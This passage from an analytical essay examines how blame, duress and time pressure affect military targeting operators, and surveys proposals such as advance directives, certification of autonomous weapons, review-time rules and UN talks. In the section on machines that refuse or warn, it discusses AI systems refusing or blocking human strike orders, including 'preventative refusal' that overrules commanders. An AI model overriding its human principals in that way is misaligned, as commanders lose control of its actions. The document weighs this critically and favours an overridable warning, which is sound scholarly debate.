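If the commander has also warned that anyone who lets a drone through will face a court-martial, and the operator fires out of fear, the threat explains her decision but probably does not excuse her. The Rome Statute allows a defence of duress only if the accused faced a threat of imminent death or serious bodily harm, acted reasonably to avoid it, and did not intend to cause a greater harm than the one they feared. A possible prison sentence or a ruined career is not such a threat. The American Manual for Courts-Martial never allows duress as a defence to killing an innocent person.

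Fabre considers a much worse threat. In 1995 Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in killing hundreds of unarmed Muslim men and boys. He told the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that his commander would have shot him if he had refused. By a narrow majority, the tribunal's appeal judges held that duress could reduce his sentence but not fully excuse killing innocent people.

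Fabre argues that a soldier whose officer orders him at gunpoint to kill innocent civilians may not obey, even to save his own life, though he may kill the officer in self-defence if he cannot protect himself otherwise. A court-martial is a lesser threat than death, so it cannot make such killing permissible either. But unlike Erdemović, who knew that his victims were unarmed, the operator does not know that the track is civilian. Her best defence is therefore an honest mistake, or obedience to an order that was not manifestly unlawful, and she does not need to plead duress.

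A threat can still reduce how much she deserves blame. It may have led her to act on weaker evidence, and the commander should have foreseen this, so he bears some responsibility for it. This is a reason to give her a lighter sentence or judge her character less harshly, and to investigate him. She remains responsible for any easy check she skipped out of fear.

### Blame and care at the console

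Moving blame upward can create the moral hazard Montgomery warns of, in which people take less care because they expect somebody else to bear the consequences. If operators know that only their commander will answer for a mistake, they may have less reason to question a label or look at a second display. On the *Vincennes*, only the people in the room could have checked the altitude display, and no change at headquarters would have helped if they had not bothered to look.

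This is a good reason not to excuse operators from all blame, but the evidence that punishment makes them more careful is weak. The American soldiers who faced electric shocks for their mistakes shot about as many friendly figures as they did without the threat. Fear of punishment can also lead operators to hide their doubts, and it cannot enable them to complete a 90-second check in 60 seconds.

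Two people can also each be fully to blame for different failures that led to the same deaths, so holding the commander responsible need not reduce the operator's blame. An investigator could ask the operator what she did in her 60 seconds, including whether she checked the track's height and sounded the alarm, and then ask the commander why a call to the tower took 90 seconds.

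## Proposals to free operators from the bind

A faster telephone line would have spared the hypothetical air-defence operator from choosing between the barracks and the aircraft. Lawyers, philosophers and officers have proposed more general remedies. Some want people to decide earlier, or to leave the fastest decisions to machines. Others would have machines flag bad orders, give reviewers more time, or protect operators who request a delay. A remedy that works for a planned strike, where the attacker's own headquarters usually sets the deadline, can be fatal in missile defence, where the enemy sets it.

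### Deciding before the clock starts

One proposal is for people to make the hard judgements in advance, when they have plenty of time, so that the operator or the weapon only has to apply them. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems that act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that nobody can stay attentive. It is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients state which treatments to give or withhold if they can no longer decide.

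To write a directive for an autonomous system, a commander would work with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow down a fast engagement in a simulator, go through each decision, and set the conditions under which the system may act. The signed directive would list the authorised missions, the expected surroundings, the commander's attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. Once deployed, the system would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive.

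A directive could have settled weeks earlier what the operator guarding the barracks should do about a slow, unidentified track. It might have required her to sound the alarm at once and to hold fire on anything climbing away from the civilian airfield. Rehearsing the scenario would probably also have shown that a call to the control tower took 90 seconds.

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, makes a similar proposal for autonomous weapon systems. He thinks the Pentagon worries too much about what an operator can do after activating a weapon. It should instead spell out what people must do beforehand:

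- The operators and planners must hold a certificate for that type of weapon.
- An order must state which commander may release it.
- The plan must restrict its targets, its area, and how long it can operate without human contact.
- The unit must report and investigate anything that goes wrong.

Deveraux would count it as appropriate human judgement if certified staff plan a lawful attack and an authorised commander approves it, even though the weapon then picks its own targets. Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to keep to the time and area the commander intended, but Deveraux finds it too vague about when a commander may use them.

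Deciding early mainly makes the duty to check easier to meet, because verification can start long before the decision window opens. An operator who follows the plan is also obeying orders. But an early decision rests on older facts. The planners at Minab had days rather than seconds, yet they worked from a classification about ten years out of date.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but there is a lot of evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, and few conversations cover everything that might happen. Devitt replies that autonomous systems, unlike patients, can be limited to a few functions and will not change their minds. This is some reassurance that the system will follow the plan, but the situation may have changed since the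 plan was made.

Another part of Devitt's scheme is a better answer. The system is supposed to identify differences between the situation it finds and the baseline in the directive. A directive for the Minab site could have stated that the building had no public entrance or playground, and required a recent image to confirm this before launch. But this check works only if somebody thinks to list the right assumption.

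One of Deveraux's own examples shows how easily a rule can go wrong. He imagines armed drones watching a road that the enemy must use to move fuel and ammunition, with permission to attack groups of three or more vehicles. An aid convoy would also meet that description. He suggests time limits as well, but the rule is safe only if the planners know who else uses the road. The Pentagon successfully tested a small munition that could search for its own targets, but according to a former deputy defence secretary whom Deveraux cites, it never fielded the weapon because its leaders feared mistaken attacks, especially over larger search areas or longer missions.

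In missile defence, people have little choice but to decide early. Deveraux thinks their most important contribution to such systems comes before an engagement, when they position the weapon, set its limits and switch it on. The loss of the Tornado in 2003 supports his view, but it also shows the danger of deciding early, because the missile crew had little time to discover that the criteria set in advance were too broad.

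### Taking people out of the fast step

Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, would go further. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he proposes that people no longer be asked to control weapons during combat. He argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and short of time, and he expects machines will eventually comply with the law better than they do.

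Several of the studies he cites are directly relevant to operators. In one experiment, Patriot operators judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Their answers varied with the order in which they received the same information, and misleading cues distorted their judgments more when they came early. In a simulation of a ship's air defences, officers gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions, and the experienced ones were as biased as the trainees. In a Norwegian study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants.

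Heller prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before the battle, when they could think slowly, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and establish that the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers. Nobody would then have to approve each shot.

Certification would release the operator from both duties, since nobody at a console would have to fire in time or verify the target first. Some of the pressure would move to the commander who activates the weapon. A superior could still order that commander to use it before the tests were finished, but the commander would usually have more than a minute to object.

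Without the operator, the last chance to catch a mistake is gone. Heller doubts that this chance is worth much. Training does little to cure automation bias, and no one could follow each decision of a large swarm of drones. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name checked almost nothing. But the officer's superiors had set that pace, and a half-hour check would have been a real safeguard. When a human check is bad, that can be a reason to improve it rather than abolish it.

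Most of the studies Heller cites show people performing badly under stress, or compare them with people who are rested and calm. They don't compare people with a weapon that has to identify the same targets, so they support his low opinion of soldiers better than his hopes for machines. Planning ahead doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Heller says only that planners are less prone to error than people in battle, and the planners at Minab were confident and wrong.

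Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the law better than soldiers. They still object to weapons that attack when no person can intervene. The law of war permits attacks on enemy combatants but does not require them, so a person can always decide not to fire, while a machine would use force whenever its instructions allowed it. George Orwell, for example, when fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers.

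In response to similar arguments, Heller says that soldiers' emotions lead to cruelty as well as mercy, and that someone bombing from a great height never sees a man holding up his trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky think the freedom to hold back matters in itself, because it leaves the outcome open until the last moment. Their case therefore does not depend on soldiers being kind.

The freedom to decline a lawful shot is of little use to an operator who expects punishment for using it. If Shany and Shereshevsky are right, militaries must do more than keep a person in the loop. They must also let that person decline without ruining their career. This argument is much weaker for missile defence, because a missile has nobody aboard to spare, and the safety of people aboard an airliner depends on the defence crew identifying it correctly rather than on mercy.

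### Machines that refuse or warn

Software could also check the order itself. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard propose "robot rules of engagement" for future AI systems. The system would first confirm that an order was authentic. It would then keep assessing whether the target was military, whether the expected civilian harm was proportionate, and whether the attackers had taken all practicable precautions. Next it would compare the order with treaties, military manuals and the rules of engagement, and look for signs that the person giving it was acting out of fear or revenge.

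If an order failed any of these tests, the system could respond in one of three ways. The table describes each response and its likely effects on the two kinds of operation.

| Response | What the system does | In a planned strike | With a missile approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive refusal | Reports the problem and lets the person give a similar order | Costs a short delay | Workable if the warning is very brief |
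| Active refusal | Rejects the order but accepts similar ones | Makes someone reconsider and order the strike again | May use up the remaining time |
| Preventative refusal | Rejects the order and blocks similar ones | Stops the strike, even if the system is wrong | Leaves the crew undefended if the system is wrong |

A formal warning from the system gives the operator evidence to show a superior. An operator who passes it on is following procedure, whereas one who only says that an image looks old may seem timid. If the system blocks the strike altogether, the operator has not disobeyed anyone.

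Grimal and Pollard suggest that such a system might have saved Iran Air Flight 655 by detecting its transponder signal. This is plausible, since the *Vincennes*'s computers had the correct data. A program that compared the crew's spoken reports with this data could have shown Captain Rogers that the aircraft was climbing, though he might have fired anyway.

The proposal is hard to reconcile with the demand for human control, because a machine that overrules a commander takes away some of the commander's control over the weapon. Grimal and Pollard compare their system to the anti-stall mechanism in an aircraft, which corrects a pilot's error. They also mention that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019.

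Their partial reply is that a system that can only check orders cannot start an attack, so its failures are less dangerous than a weapon's. This is convincing for most planned strikes, because a force can usually carry out a wrongly blocked strike later, but not for a ship under attack, which could be sunk if the system wrongly blocks a shot. Grimal and Pollard themselves prefer the mildest response, "a word of caution", even for an order to launch nuclear weapons. A warning that a person can override preserves human control and still gives the operator a reason to stop.

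A warning system also needs independent information, since one that used the same database as the reviewers would not have flagged the Minab strike. The version of Maven revised after that strike can look for reasons to reject a target and comes closest to putting this idea into practice.

Such a program could save a lot of work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets are mistakes, and the program flags eight of them along with 5% of the valid targets. At half an hour per target, reviewing the 58 or so flagged targets would take about 29 hours, whereas reviewing all 1,000 would take 500. But the program would miss two of the mistaken targets, and reviewers who trusted it might check those two less carefully than before.

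### Giving reviewers more time

A military could also order its reviewers to slow down. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group of researchers, lists "sufficient time for deliberation" as one condition for meaningful human control, according to Heller. Commanders could make this a rule by setting a minimum review period for planned strikes and capping the number of targets each reviewer may handle.

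Such a rule makes it easier for officers to obey both their orders and the laws of war. If an order forbids anyone to approve a strike on a building in under 30 minutes, an officer who takes 30 minutes is obeying it, and has time to ask for a newer image. The same minimum limits each officer to 16 targets in an eight-hour shift. A commander who wants 400 strikes a day then has to find 25 reviewers instead of telling one exhausted officer to work faster.

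A reviewer could still let the half hour pass without checking anything, so the rule should also require specific checks, such as obtaining an image taken within the past week and searching a public map.

Requiring a second reviewer is a familiar safeguard. Grimal and Pollard mention the American "two-man rule", under which two people verify a nuclear launch order at each stage. A second reviewer adds less when both reviewers rely on the same information. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 20 of every 100 mistaken targets. An equally careful colleague who works independently would miss only four of those 20. But if the first reviewer missed 15 of the 20 because of errors in a database, a colleague who relies on the same database would miss at least those 15 too.

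The review does the most military harm when the enemy can move before it is finished. If a mobile missile launcher drives away ten minutes after firing, a half-hour rule makes it impossible to hit, and it may fire at a city again the next day. An exemption for such targets is reasonable, but commanders under pressure might call every target urgent. The exemption should therefore depend on what would be lost by waiting rather than the target's importance. The rule could require the commander to write down the expected loss before the strike.

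Applying the minimum period only to facts that change slowly would also help. In Gaza, the Israeli army could have required half an hour to establish who a suspected militant was, days before any strike, and still let the final check of his location and the civilians around him be as quick as necessary. The army would have needed more staff and lost some targets, but it could still have struck a man when it found him.

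A minimum decision period makes no sense for a crew with a missile a minute away. In April 2003 the Air Force imposed a milder rule, requiring Patriot batteries to get permission for every shot, and even that in effect removed them from the fight. A force has to gain time for missile defence in other ways, such as detecting missiles farther out. Closing the airspace to airliners, which Iran failed to do in January 2020, removes the most dangerous source of confusion.

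### Protecting the person who pauses

Allowing officers more time helps little if they are afraid to use it. A military could therefore give operators a right to ask for time on the record. The officer with the old image would enter a short request saying that the image was out of date and that a newer one would take five minutes. The superior would have to grant the request or sign a refusal. This would mainly ease the duty to obey, because the request could not count as disobedience or harm the officer's career.

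In the simple model of the decision to fire, abolishing the penalty for a justified delay would raise the operator's threshold for firing on the same target from 0.15 back to 0.5. Investigators could also use the signed refusal to identify who decided to go ahead without the check.

Commanders may fear that nervous or lazy officers would use the right as an excuse not to act. To prevent this, the rule could protect a request only if the officer names a missing fact and states how long it would take to obtain. An officer who only repeated the same worries would not be protected. The right would also lapse when the decision window closed, so it would not excuse a crew that failed to respond to an incoming missile in time.

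A harder case is an officer who asks for time, is refused and then approves the strike. Full immunity would encourage officers to record a doubt about every target as insurance, and superiors would soon stop reading the requests. Without any immunity, an officer's honest record of doubt could help to convict them. A reasonable compromise is to protect the request but not the later approval, which a court would judge on the evidence the officer had, including the superior's answer.

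The most serious weakness of this proposal is that a written right can't stop a superior from punishing a hesitant officer informally, with dull work or a poor report. Reviews could reduce this risk if they looked for needless haste as well as needless delay. At present, the harm from delay is often easier to see. Everyone knows when a target escapes or a missile hits a ship, but an army may never learn that it killed the wrong man unless it investigates. Reviewers could examine a random sample of strikes and compare how long the officer took with how long each strike could have waited.

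Deveraux wants a database of mishaps with autonomous weapons, like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety, and says that a commander or operator should not automatically lose their job over a mistaken attack. But a database of mishaps would leave out the strikes that somebody stopped in time. Including those would show commanders what pauses had prevented, as well as any problems they had caused.

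Recent American policy has been tougher on delay. Hegseth's memo on defences against drones requires officials to explain refusals in writing, but an even-handed rule would also require them to explain rushed approvals.

In missile defence, the right to ask for time is nearly useless during an engagement, but reviews afterwards could help. American ships had challenged many Iranian military aircraft in the month before the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner. A study of how those aircraft behaved might have given the next crew a better idea of what an ordinary encounter looked like.

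### The UN talks

Governments have discussed some of these questions at the United Nations for about a decade. In 2016, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particularly harmful weapons, set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. In 2019, the group agreed on guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines.

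The group's 2023 report, as Deveraux describes it, came closer to practical rules. It called on states to limit the types of targets an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and to train the operators. People make all these decisions before activation, so they fit Deveraux's and Devitt's proposals better than a demand for a person to approve each shot. None of these measures gives an operator a minimum time to think.

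States still disagree about how much human control to require. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding treaty to ensure meaningful human control. The United States has maintained that the existing law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and prefers the term "appropriate human judgement". In 2024 Russia said it was inappropriate even to bring meaningful human control into the discussion, because the idea had no general relation to law. The ICRC wants people to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and switch them off in time, and wants a ban on those that target people.

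In 2025 Shany and Shereshevsky thought the group was unlikely to agree on a new treaty, although some states were still pushing for one. Deveraux wrote in January 2026 that the UN had reached consensus only on basic guidelines, and he did not expect binding restrictions to follow.

Even a successful treaty might do little for officers who approve targets from a list. The expert group deals with weapons that select and engage targets themselves, while AI targeting support leaves the attack to people. Shany and Shereshevsky see an important moral difference between the two because a person can still decline a recommendation. The Israeli officers had that choice for each name on Lavender's list, even if they made it quickly.
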